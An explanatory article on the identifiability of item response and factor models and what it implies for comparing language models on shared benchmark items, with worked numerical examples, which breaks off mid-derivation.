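# Identifiability of latent-trait models and the comparison of AI systems across shared test items

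## What is a latent-trait model, and when is it identified?

A latent-trait model is a statistical model that explains test results by the test taker's ability, which cannot be observed directly. Psychologists and educational testers built these models for people. The branch for answers marked right or wrong is called item response theory, and the branch for continuous scores is called factor analysis. AI researchers now fit the same models to benchmark results, with language models as the test takers. A test taker, human or machine, is called an agent, and a single scored question or task is called an item.

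A latent-trait model assigns each agent an ability and each item a difficulty, sometimes along with other properties, and uses these values to compute the probability of a correct answer. The model is identified if different sets of values always give different probabilities for the answers. Otherwise, the answers can't uniquely determine the abilities. The common models are not identified without added constraints. This is usually harmless, but sometimes it causes problems that more data can't fix.

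### What a percentage mixes together

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports scores for three language models on MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on a task from the paper's own ProofGrid benchmark. The ProofGrid task requires machine-checkable proofs in simple propositional logic.

| Agent | MATH 500 | Proof writing |
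|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Each percentage summarizes a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each item. The response matrix is the full table of these digits, with a row for each agent and a column for each item.

DeepSeek 3.1 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on both MATH 500 and the proofs. But if someone had run GPT-4.1 only on MATH 500 and DeepSeek 3.1 only on the proofs, their scores would have been 87.6% and 49%, and GPT-4.1 would have looked far stronger. A raw percentage depends on both the agent and the items it was given, and the percentage alone is not enough to separate their effects.

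Such gaps are common. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow interfaces, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals among the causes. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated the effect of empty cells on rankings. With every cell filled, ranking by average score reproduced the true order of 12 simulated language models perfectly. In another scenario, eight security products faced six types of attack, with a third of the cells empty and one mediocre product tested only on the easy attacks. The rank correlation between average scores and true ability fell to 0.809, while a latent-trait model recovered the full order. Kang generated the answers from the same model that the analysis then fitted, with 500 trials in every filled cell. The simulations therefore show how well the correction works when the model is true,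 but whether it is true of real AI systems is an open question.

### The logistic models, one parameter at a time

All three standard models for right-or-wrong answers use the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It serves as the link function between ability and success. Write θᵢ for the ability of agent i, bⱼ for the difficulty of item j, and Xᵢⱼ = 1 for a correct answer. The simplest model, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL, also bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

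P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

An agent of ability 1 succeeds on an item of difficulty 2 with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Some papers flip the sign of the item's parameter. For example, *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds an item's easiness instead of subtracting its difficulty, which is the same model.

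The two-parameter model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination aⱼ, the steepness of its curve:

P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

With a = 2, the same agent on the same item succeeds with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. The steeper the item (the larger its a), the more sharply it separates agents just above its difficulty from agents just below it.

In the 2PL, once the item parameters are known, the ability estimate depends on an agent's answers only through a weighted total, in which each correct answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports two language models with the same raw accuracy, 0.833, but clearly different estimated abilities. The paper attributes the difference to one model doing better on the harder and more discriminating items, but in the 2PL an item's difficulty does not affect the weight of a correct answer. Under the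 Rasch model all the weights are equal, so two agents with the same total on the same items always receive the same ability estimate, whichever items they got right.

The three-parameter model (3PL), which Birnbaum introduced in 1968, adds a guessing parameter cⱼ:

P(Xᵢⱼ = 1) = cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013), in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter*, explain the formula as a process in which the agent knows the answer with the 2PL probability and otherwise guesses, with probability cⱼ of being right. For a question with four options and c = 0.25, the agent above now succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.34, and most of those successes are lucky guesses.

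To extend the formula for one answer to a whole response matrix, the three models assume local independence, which means that once ability and the item parameters are fixed, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. The probability of the matrix is then the product of the probabilities of its cells. Items can still be correlated across agents, because agents differ in ability. For example, if two Rasch items have difficulty 0, and half the agents have ability 2 and half have ability −2, each item has a pass rate of 50%. If the items were unrelated, agents would pass both 25% of the time. They actually pass both 39.5% of the time, and the excess is due entirely to ability, since strong agents tend to pass both items and weak agents tend to fail both. Two questions about the same piece of code would probably violate local independence, because an agent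 that misreads the code would get both wrong.

For continuous scores, such as average points on a set of benchmarks, the counterpart is the linear factor model. With one factor it reads

Yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is an intercept, λⱼ is the loading (how many points the score rises with each unit of ability) and εᵢⱼ is an error independent of ability and of the other errors. On a benchmark with intercept 60 and loading 8, an agent of ability 1 has an expected score of 68. The kinship with the 2PL shows when one multiplies out its bracket: aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) equals aⱼθᵢ − aⱼbⱼ, a straight line in ability with slope aⱼ and intercept −aⱼbⱼ. The 2PL passes that line through the logistic curve and the factor model uses it directly. Independent errors play the part of local independence. With several factors a further freedom appears, since one can rotate the factors into one another.

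### When different parameters give the same answers

The general idea of identification developed in economics and factor analysis. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considered a market where an economist sees only prices and quantities. Each observation is the point where a demand line and a supply line cross, and both lines shift from period to period. Any pair of slopes for the two lines fits the data, however many points the economist collects. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, stated the problem for any model with unobserved variables. One of their main examples was the factor analysis of intelligence tests, and they thanked Rasch and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone for discussions. Although they credited several predecessors, *A Spectral Method for Identifiable Grade of Membership Analysis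 with Binary Responses* (2023) dates the statistical study of identifiability to their paper.

Their definitions carry over directly. Let ξ stand for all the parameters of a model together, every ability and every item parameter, and let P(x; ξ) be the probability of the response matrix x. Two parameter values ξ and ξ′ are observationally equivalent if

P(x; ξ) = P(x; ξ′) for every possible response matrix x.

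The model is identified if ξ and ξ′ are equivalent only when ξ = ξ′. A quantity computed from ξ, such as the difference between two abilities, is identified if it takes the same value at any two equivalent points. The quantity of interest can therefore be identified even when the model is not. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) gives a case in which the mean of a distribution is identified but the distribution itself is not, because the observations cannot distinguish between any two distributions with the same mean.

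The definition assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, make this concrete by holding the agents and items fixed and letting the number of independent copies of the whole response matrix grow without limit. Much of psychometrics instead lets the number of agents grow and treats their abilities as draws from a population. Independent repetition is unrealistic for students, because they remember the questions, but an evaluator can put the same question hundreds of times to a language model that samples its answers at random. In the limit, repetition gives the success probability of every cell, and the remaining algebraic question is whether the table of probabilities determines the parameters.

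In the Rasch model it does not. Let two agents have abilities 0 and 1.5, and let an item have difficulty 0.5. They pass it with probabilities σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and σ(1) = 0.73. Add 10 to both abilities and to the difficulty, and the probabilities stay put, because

(θᵢ + k) − (bⱼ + k) = θᵢ − bⱼ

for any constant k. No experiment with these agents and items can favour 0 and 1.5 over 10 and 11.5.

Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty is the only change that leaves all the success probabilities the same. This follows from the log-odds of success, log[P/(1 − P)], which equal θᵢ − bⱼ in the Rasch model. If the first agent's ability is set to zero, its log-odds on each item equal minus that item's difficulty. Any other agent's ability is then its log-odds on item 1 minus the first agent's log-odds on the same item, so every parameter has one value. Setting θ₁ = 0 is an identification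 constraint, a convention that picks one member from each set of equivalent values. Van der Linden and Barrett (2015), in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, note that fixing the difficulty of one item, or the mean of a group of parameters, works equally well. The choice of convention changes the reported numbers but not the differences between abilities, so an ability of zero does not mean that an agent has no ability.

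The plain Rasch model is identified up to a shift, and setting θ₁ = 0 identifies it exactly. The 2PL is identified only up to a shift and a stretch of its scale. Cui and Xu (2026) point out in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* that linear factor models can be shifted and stretched in the same way.

Local identification is a weaker condition, which means that no equivalent parameter values lie close to the true ones, though some may lie far away. If discriminations may be negative, reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination in the 2PL leaves all probabilities unchanged. The scale can therefore be turned upside down, with the best agent at the bottom, even after its zero and unit are fixed. Requiring positive discriminations rules this out. The usual check for local identification uses the Fisher information matrix, which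 measures how fast the probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. Suzuki and colleagues applied this check to the 2PL with one ability set to zero. They found that the only direction without information is the one that stretches the scale, provided that no discrimination is zero and the abilities are not all equal.

The proviso is needed because some parameters are not identified at all. An item with zero discrimination has a pass rate of one half for every agent, so any difficulty fits it equally well. Koopmans had encountered the same problem in economics. An economist can recover the demand line for a crop by assuming that rainfall affects supply but not demand, but only if rainfall really does affect supply. Whether a parameter is identified can therefore depend on the true parameter values as well as on the model's formula.

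Identification also depends on which systems took which items. Suppose that three systems took only items 1 and 2, and three others took only items 3 and 4. One can then shift the scale of each block independently, so no comparison across the blocks is identified. Kang's simulations required at least two items for each system and at least three systems for each item, and this design satisfies both requirements.

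Software may still report abilities for all six agents. A Bayesian fit, which starts from prior beliefs about the parameters, always returns an answer, and Kang's fit used a prior centred on zero for every ability. San Martín and colleagues explain that this does not solve the problem, because the observations update only the identified part of the model and the rest of the output comes from the prior. In the broken design, the comparison between the two groups of agents would depend only on the prior.

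### Identification, precision and fit

Identification does not depend on sample size. Koopmans deliberately separated the two, asking what could be inferred even from infinitely many observations and leaving sampling variation for later. Van der Linden and Barrett state the practical consequence that a parameter that is not identified has no consistent estimator, meaning no method whose estimates converge to the true value as data accumulate.

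Imprecision looks similar to non-identification in a single dataset, but it shrinks as the data grow. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) studies a relative of the guessing parameter, the pass rate at the very bottom of the scale. With 1,000 examinees, the estimate depended heavily on the analyst's prior, with a sensitivity of 0.310. With 64,000, the sensitivity fell to 0.033, whereas an unidentified parameter would have kept depending on the prior. Adding respondents is an awkward remedy for AI evaluation, because the information comes from weak agents that fail the item, and adding items does not help. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes more broadly that evaluators often have few language models and very many questions, while the precision of the item parameters depends mainly on the number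 of respondents.

A model can be formally identified and still have parameters that the available data cannot reliably separate. *CurveShift* (2026) fitted a 2PL to results of AI agents and added a term for newer models doing unexpectedly well on hard tasks. Changes in that term could be offset almost perfectly by changes in the discrimination of the hard tasks, so the likelihood was nearly flat along a ridge. Enough data of the right kind would separate the two, but the fit could not do so reliably with the data at hand. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) treats this as a question of "practical identifiability", separate from formal identifiability. This is probably the identifiability problem that evaluators of AI systems run into most.

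Finally, a model fits if it is at least approximately true. Van der Linden and Barrett mention a "0PL" model in which all items are identical and success depends on ability alone. It is fully identified but would describe hardly any real test. Identification can even make misfit visible. The Rasch model implies that the gap in log-odds between two agents is the same on every item. As a crude illustration, we can treat each benchmark in the table above as one item. DeepSeek 3.1 leads GPT-4.1 by 0.42 on MATH 500 and by 0.58 on the proofs, which is roughly constant. But Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-4.1 by 0.36 on MATH 500 and by 3.37 on the proofs. With 500 questions, the sampling error in the MATH 500 gap is about 0.2, far too small to explain that difference. The Rasch model therefore fails here, and more questions of the same kind would only make the misfit clearer.

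DeepSeek's lead over Gemini on MATH 500 is only two or three questions out of 500, which is too small to support a theory. It is also hard to tell from such a small table whether the 2PL would fit. The 2PL has five free parameters, one more than the Rasch model, and the table has six cells, so only one restriction is left to test.

Koopmans and Reiersol distinguished assumptions that data can refute from those that data cannot. Data can refute the assumption of equal gaps across items, as Gemini's scores show, but not the convention θ₁ = 0, which rules out no pattern of answers. They also warned against choosing a model because it makes the parameter of interest identifiable. An evaluator who assumes equal discriminations to remove the stretch is making a claim about the items that may be false.

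## Why must a model be identified before scores are compared?

No test result can favour one of two observationally equivalent parameter values over the other, because both give it the same probability. Suppose "A is more able than B" is true at one parameter value and false at an equivalent one. A test result could support the claim only by favouring the first value over the second, which it cannot do. A comparison of agents therefore has empirical content only if it is true at all equivalent parameter values or false at all of them.

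This rule is the definition of an identified quantity, applied to a quantity whose only values are true and false. Measurement theorists reached the same rule in a different way. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, called a numerical statement empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every transformation appropriate to the scale. A false statement can therefore be meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from the measurement theorist Roberts, the claim to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo, which is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit. "This room is twice as warm as the street" is not meaningful, because it is true of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius but false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50.

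Suppes's rule requires a list of permitted transformations, which for a latent-trait model follows from the formula. Van der Linden and Barrett contrast this with the psychologist S. S. Stevens's older classification, which defines the types of scale but provides no way to determine which type a test has produced.

### Four claims and three kinds of freedom

If agents A, B and C have abilities 4, 2 and 1, all four claims in the table below are true. Each column transforms the scores in a way that one kind of freedom allows: adding 10 to every score, multiplying by 3 and then adding 10, or replacing each score x with 2ˣ.

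| Claim | Shift: 14, 12, 11 | Shift and positive stretch: 22, 16, 13 | Any increasing transformation: 16, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is above B | Holds: 14 > 12 | Holds: 22 > 16 | Holds: 16 > 4 |
| A leads B by 2 | Holds: 14 − 12 = 2 | Fails: 22 − 16 = 6 | Fails: 16 − 4 = 12 |
| A's lead over B is twice B's lead over C | Holds: 2 = 2 × 1 | Holds: 6 = 2 × 3 | Fails: 12 = 6 × 2 |
| A is twice as able as B | Fails: 14/12 = 1.17 | Fails: 22/16 = 1.38 | Fails: 16/4 = 4 |

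Each "fails" in the table needs only one counterexample, while each "holds" follows from general algebra. A shift cancels when we subtract one score from another. A stretch multiplies every gap between scores by the same number, which cancels when we divide one gap by another. Increasing transformations preserve order by definition. A negative stretch would reverse the order, so even the first row would no longer hold.

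The Rasch model belongs in the first column. Under it, a lead of 2 means that A's odds of success are e² ≈ 7.4 times B's on every item, so A passes 88% of the time on any item that B passes half the time. The 2PL belongs in the second column, as does the model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places AI systems and benchmarks on one capability scale. Its formula for a system's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), which is the 2PL with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Multiplying every capability C and difficulty D by 3 and dividing every slope α by 3 leaves all the predicted scores unchanged but turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 6.

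The third column applies when an analyst has established only the order. The identifiability theorem in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* guarantees only that equivalent solutions give the same ranking of agents and the same ranking of items, so it supports only the first row of the table. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction in Stevens's terms, treating leaderboard ranks as an ordinal scale and item-response capability scores as an interval scale, whose zero is arbitrary.

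The claim that one system is "twice as able" as another fails in all three columns because each allows a shift. It would hold if only the unit could change, as between kelvin and rankine, two temperature scales that both start at absolute zero. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) tested its own ability measure for this property. The measure depends on a reference language model, so the paper computed the abilities of twelve examinees under three different references. The resulting abilities correlated at 0.985 or higher, and one reference gave values about 1.46 times those of another. The paper presents this only as a check on the possibility of a ratio scale. The correlations are weak evidence for one, since Celsius and Fahrenheit readings also correlate perfectly, even though their zero points differ. A ratio scale also requires the line relating two sets of abilities to pass through zero.

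An evaluator can often fix a failed claim by stating what it leaves implicit. Dzhafarov argues in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* that this works for any logically unambiguous statement, provided the constants that change with the scale are made explicit. In the 2PL, "A leads B by 2" has no fixed meaning, but "A leads B by twice the distance between B and C" does. "Twice as able" can become "has twice the odds of success on every item", which in the Rasch model is a lead of log 2, or 0.69.

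Comparing averages requires the same care as comparing gaps. Suppose agents A, B and C score 4, 2 and 1, and one developer made A and C while another made B. The first developer's mean ability is 2.5, and the second's is 2. If only the order of the agents is meaningful, the scores could equally be 2.5, 2 and 1, which lowers the first developer's mean to 1.75, below the second's. *Measured Inference*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, defends using the theory of meaningfulness in cases like this to judge when a statistical result entails the research hypothesis someone wants to draw from it.

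### Why more data do not help

An unidentified parameter has no consistent estimator, a result that van der Linden and Barrett credit to Gabrielsen (1978). Lecture slides from the University of Toronto prove it by contradiction. The two Rasch agents from earlier could have abilities of 0 and 1.5 or, with every difficulty raised by 10, abilities of 10 and 11.5. Suppose that some method consistently estimates the first agent's ability. Its estimates must converge to 0 if the first set of values is true and to 10 if the second is. But the estimates are computed from the responses alone, and the responses have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimates do too and cannot converge to different values. The argument does not rule out a consistent estimator of the gap between the agents, which is 1.5 in both cases.

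An arbitrary zero point doesn't affect comparisons, but in other models the ranking itself depends on the missing information. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies language models that compare candidates in pairs, where a known feature x of each candidate, such as length, may sway the judge. The judge responds to θ + cx, where θ is the candidate's quality and cx is the bias. Suppose A is short (x = 0) with quality 1, and B is long (x = 1) with quality 0.5. If c = 1, the judge behaves as if A had quality 1 and B had quality 1.5. An unbiased judge would produce the same win rates if B's quality really were 1.5, so the win rates alone can't determine which candidate is better.

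The paper proves that if each candidate has its own quality parameter, no choice of pairs and no number of repeats can separate quality from bias. The two can be separated if each piece of content appears in two versions that have different values of x but share one quality parameter, because the judge's preference between the versions can then come only from the bias. This design assumes that the two versions are equally good.

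Software may fit an unidentified model without any warning. In *Identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2007) explain that when parameters are unidentified, tests and confidence intervals lack a clear interpretation and standard distributional results fail even in large samples. They also describe a study of the returns to schooling whose model was close to unidentified. It relied on instruments, variables meant to shift schooling without otherwise affecting earnings. When Bound, Jaeger and Baker replaced the instruments with random numbers, they obtained very similar estimates and standard errors from 329,000 observations. The original instruments carried little information, and this had not been apparent from the sample size or the standard errors.

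Identification does not guarantee a consistent estimator, although Dufour and Hsiao consider the exceptions pathological in most practical work. Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, gives an example. Suppose that n scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.1, the standard error never falls below about 0.32, however large n becomes, and no other method estimates the mean consistently. Similarly, if a single evaluation run disturbed all of an agent's scores together, a longer run would not average the disturbance away, though independent runs would.

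### What a prior can and cannot supply

Bayesian statisticians have long disagreed about whether identifiability matters in their approach. Lindley wrote in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, suggests that in the broadest sense a Bayesian model is identified if its posterior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. A proper prior guarantees this, so the question becomes how much of the answer came from the data rather than the prior.

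By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two parameter values are their prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. Equivalent values give any data the same probability, so this ratio is 1 and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds.

San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, give an example in which a parameter has three possible values. The probability of success on a trial is 1/2 under the first value and 1/3 under both the second and the third. The prior probabilities of the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After one success the posterior probabilities are 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and after one failure they are 0.43, 0.46 and 0.11. The second value remains four times as probable as the third in both cases, although the changes in all three probabilities can look like learning about each value. If the third value is the true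 one, the probability of the second approaches 80% as the number of trials grows.

San Martín and colleagues simulated a case with the same structure but continuous parameters. They drew 200 observations from a normal distribution whose mean is the sum of two parameters, ψ = 5 and λ = 2, so only the sum is identified. With a standard normal prior on each parameter, the estimates were 7.1 for the sum and 3.3 for ψ, and the 95% interval for ψ (1.9 to 4.7) excluded the true value. The data determined the estimate of the sum, but it was split roughly in half because the two priors were identical. With the widest of the four priors they tried, the estimate of the sum was still 7.1, but the estimate of ψ was 44.3.

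That last number is partly an artefact, since the exact posterior mean of ψ would have stayed near 3.5. San Martín and colleagues attribute the erratic output to the sampling algorithm, which mixes very slowly under wide priors. They show that its convergence does not depend on identification as such, so an evaluator can't use a well-behaved sampler as evidence that a parameter is identified. In this simulation, the tightest prior gave the smoothest run, but the resulting estimate was wrong and had little apparent uncertainty.

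A prior can identify a parameter by giving some values probability zero. In an example from San Martín and González, the observations have mean |*a*|, so the data cannot distinguish *a* from −*a*. A prior that gives negative values probability zero identifies *a*, but one that only favours positive values does not, however strongly it favours them. Requiring positive discriminations in the 2PL works the same way. This dogmatic prior is sensible if the evaluator is sure that abler agents do better on every item.

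Softer priors also have legitimate uses. A prior centred on zero sets a convenient origin for the Rasch scale without affecting any comparison between connected agents. A prior based on earlier tests may contain real information about an agent. But if a ranking depends on the unidentified part of the model, the evidence for it comes from those earlier tests, and an evaluator should say so.

### Prediction without identified parameters

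Identification is largely unnecessary if the only goal is to predict results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new AI system's missing benchmark scores from the ones already available. Its predictor, BenchPress, treats the table of transformed scores as approximately a matrix of rank 2, so each entry has the form u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where the u's belong to the AI system and the v's to the benchmark. Many changes to these factors, such as doubling every u and halving every v, leave every prediction the same, so BenchPress can predict scores even though its factors are not identified.

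Good predictions are not evidence about the factors, because all equivalent solutions have identical errors on held-out scores. The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't support interpreting u₁ as "general ability."

Prediction also has its own identification requirement: the data must determine the probability in the empty cell. Parameter values that give the same probabilities for every cell an evaluator can observe may give different probabilities for other cells. For instance, when two groups of agents have no items in common, shifting one group's scale by 2 can change an agent's predicted pass rate on an item from the other group from 50% to 88%.

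### Raw accuracy on a shared item set

If every agent takes the same items under the same conditions, an evaluator can compare them by counting correct answers. An agent's expected accuracy on those items is the average of its success probabilities. The distribution of responses determines this average without any latent model, so the evaluator can make useful, identified claims such as "A has higher expected accuracy than B on these 500 questions."

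In all three logistic models with positive discriminations, a more able agent has a higher probability of success on every item, and so a higher expected accuracy on any shared set of items. Ranking agents by accuracy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by ability, apart from sampling noise. If the order changes from one part of the test to another by more than noise would explain, the assumption of a single ability is wrong.

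Accuracy is less straightforward when the claim extends beyond the items on the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this in a 2026 publication, AI 800-3. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose an agent always passes 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample from a wider population, the estimate of generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5 percentage points, and repeating the same questions will not reduce it.

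NIST evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks and warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models that can treat question difficulties as random draws. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Results on "Penguins in a Table" varied more between questions but were more consistent on each one. For estimating generalized accuracy on a task like that, adding new questions helps more than repeating runs.

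Comparisons also fail when systems have no shared set of test items. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public records on 62 AI systems. The evaluator METR had published time horizons (the length of task that a system completes half the time) for 26 of them, all closed, and for none of the 35 open-weight systems, so this measure cannot directly compare the two groups. Costa adds that a score also depends on the prompting, the computing budget and the judge, so two agents' scores may not be comparable even if they answered the same questions.

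When a new benchmark replaces an old one, raw percentages don't determine how to continue the series of scores. Costa compared six systems with results on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentages, the line from old scores to new had a slope of 1.31, so a ten-point lead on MMLU corresponded to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the slope was 0.98 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), close to the 1 that a constant difference in difficulty would produce. Six systems are too few to say much about either slope, but whether the new test is a uniformly harder version of the old one depends on the scale, and so on the choice of link function.

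### Identified, but perhaps not the intended trait

The strongest objection is that identification cannot show that a scale measures what it is named for. Suppose some agents have seen test questions in training, and this raises agent i's log-odds of success by the same amount mᵢ on every item. The log-odds are then θᵢ + mᵢ − bⱼ. A Rasch model will fit perfectly, but after the usual constraint it will identify only θᵢ + mᵢ, the sum of skill and memorization. As with San Martín and colleagues' two parameters, the evaluator cannot separate the two terms, but here the software reports only their sum, under the label "ability".

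*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the scores of 66 language models from before November 2023 on MMLU with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored clearly higher, although MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. The total scores alone can't show whether the newer models were more capable or had seen leaked questions. Item-level results can help if the leak is uneven, because a language model that has seen only some of the questions will do unexpectedly well on those, and a latent-trait model with a single ability will fit badly. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million item-level responses from 444 models. But if memorization helped equally on every item, even a complete response matrix would not reveal it, and the evaluator would need fresh questions or knowledge of the training data.

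*Position* (2025) argues against evaluating AI with tests made for people, using a personality questionnaire as its example. A language model can complete the questionnaire and receive a score, but if the questions load on the underlying factors differently than they do in people, the score may not predict the behaviour it predicts in people.

A validity check still requires identification, because it needs a definite set of scores. For example, researchers might correlate estimated abilities with how useful the agents are at work. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves that correlation unchanged. But if equivalent parameter values rank the agents differently, as with the biased judge, the same responses are compatible with both a high correlation and a low one, so the check has no definite result.

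## What can be recovered from difficulty and discrimination models?

Suppose that every agent answers every item, and that repeated runs reveal each agent's probability of success on each item. A fixed-effects model treats each ability as an unknown constant, not as a draw from a population. If we convert the probabilities to log-odds, written ηᵢⱼ, the 2PL becomes a set of equations:

ηᵢⱼ = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

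With N agents and M items, there are NM equations and N + 2M unknowns. In the Rasch model, where every aⱼ equals 1, the equations leave only the common shift undetermined, but in the 2PL they leave more undetermined.

### Shifting and stretching the scale

Suppose that a second set of values, marked with primes, gives the same log-odds. Subtracting agent k's equation from agent i's removes the difficulty:

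aⱼ(θᵢ − θₖ) = a′ⱼ(θ′ᵢ − θ′ₖ)

If no discrimination is zero and the two agents differ in ability, we can divide:

(θ′ᵢ − θ′ₖ) / (θᵢ − θₖ) = aⱼ / a′ⱼ

The left side is the same for every item, and the right side is the same for every pair of agents. Both must therefore equal a single constant, u. Every gap between abilities is multiplied by u and every discrimination is divided by it. Substituting back into the original equations gives the difficulties:

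θ′ᵢ = uθᵢ + v,  b′ⱼ = ubⱼ + v,  a′ⱼ = aⱼ/u

The formulas hold for any v and any nonzero u. Van der Linden and Barrett derive the same formulas for the case of positive discriminations by asking which functions could map one fit's parameters to another's.

As a numerical check, suppose agents A, B and C have abilities −1, 0 and 2. Item 1 has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, and item 2 has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 1. With u = 2 and v = 3, the abilities become 1, 3 and 7, the difficulties become 3 and 5, and the discriminations become 0.5 and 0.25.

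| Agent and item | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|
| A, item 1 | 1 × (−1 − 0) = −1 | 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1 |
| A, item 2 | 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = −1 | 0.25 × (1 − 5) = −1 |
| B, item 1 | 1 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.5 × (3 − 3) = 0 |
| B, item 2 | 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5 | 0.25 × (3 − 5) = −0.5 |
| C, item 1 | 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 | 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 2 |
| C, item 2 | 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 | 0.25 × (7 − 5) = 0.5 |

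C's lead over B has grown from 2 to 4, but it is still twice B's lead over A. Item 1 is still twice as steep as item 2, and C's log-odds on item 1 exceed B's by 2, as before. Ratios of ability gaps, ratios of discriminations and log-odds gaps on a given item are identified.

Many programs fit the 2PL as a straight line, aⱼθᵢ + βⱼ, and report the intercept βⱼ = −aⱼbⱼ as the item's easiness. Shifts and positive stretches of the scale preserve the order of the difficulties, but a shift can change the order of the intercepts. In the example, the intercepts are 0 and −0.5. Adding 2 to every ability and difficulty changes them to −2 and −1.5, so item 1 now looks harder than item 2 instead of easier. This happens because the intercept is the log-odds of a correct answer from an agent at the zero point of the scale, and the shift moves that point to −2 on the original scale. The two items' curves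 cross at −1, and item 2 is easier below that. The identifiability theorem in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* covers the order of the abilities, the discriminations and the intercepts. It holds for the first two, but this example contradicts it for the intercepts.

### Turning the scale upside down

The reflection, which flips the sign of every parameter, is the case u = −1 and v = 0. In the example, the abilities of A, B and C become 1, 0 and −2, the difficulties become 0 and −1, and the discriminations become −1 and −0.5. C's log-odds on item 1 are still −1 × (−2 − 0) = 2. But A now has the highest ability and C the lowest, even though C passes both items more often than A or B.

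*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which models both the accuracy of language models and the length of their reasoning, requires only that the discriminations have a positive sum. This picks one of the two mirror-image solutions but still lets individual items have negative discriminations.

Whether a fit allows negative discrimination matters when an answer key is wrong. If the key marks a wrong option as correct, more able agents may do worse on the item, which makes its discrimination negative. A fit that allows negative values can expose the faulty item, while one that forbids them will probably give a discrimination of zero. Faulty items are not rare. *MMGist* (2026) ran twelve models on 23,250 items from multimodal benchmarks. On 695 of the items, no model was marked correct, and manual checks confirmed defects in 27.8% of those.

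### The one direction without information

The argument above shows which distant parameter values are equivalent. For small changes, Suzuki and colleagues found that the stretch is the only direction without information once the first agent's ability is fixed at zero. To prove it, they write the Fisher information matrix of the remaining 2M + N − 1 parameters as

I = JᵀWJ

Here J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how fast each log-odds changes with each parameter. W is a diagonal matrix with entries p(1 − p), where p is a cell's success probability. These entries are positive unless p is 0 or 1, so a direction carries no information only if moving along it leaves every log-odds unchanged to first order.

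Write ȧⱼ, ḃⱼ and θ̇ᵢ for small changes in the parameters. The log-odds stay put if

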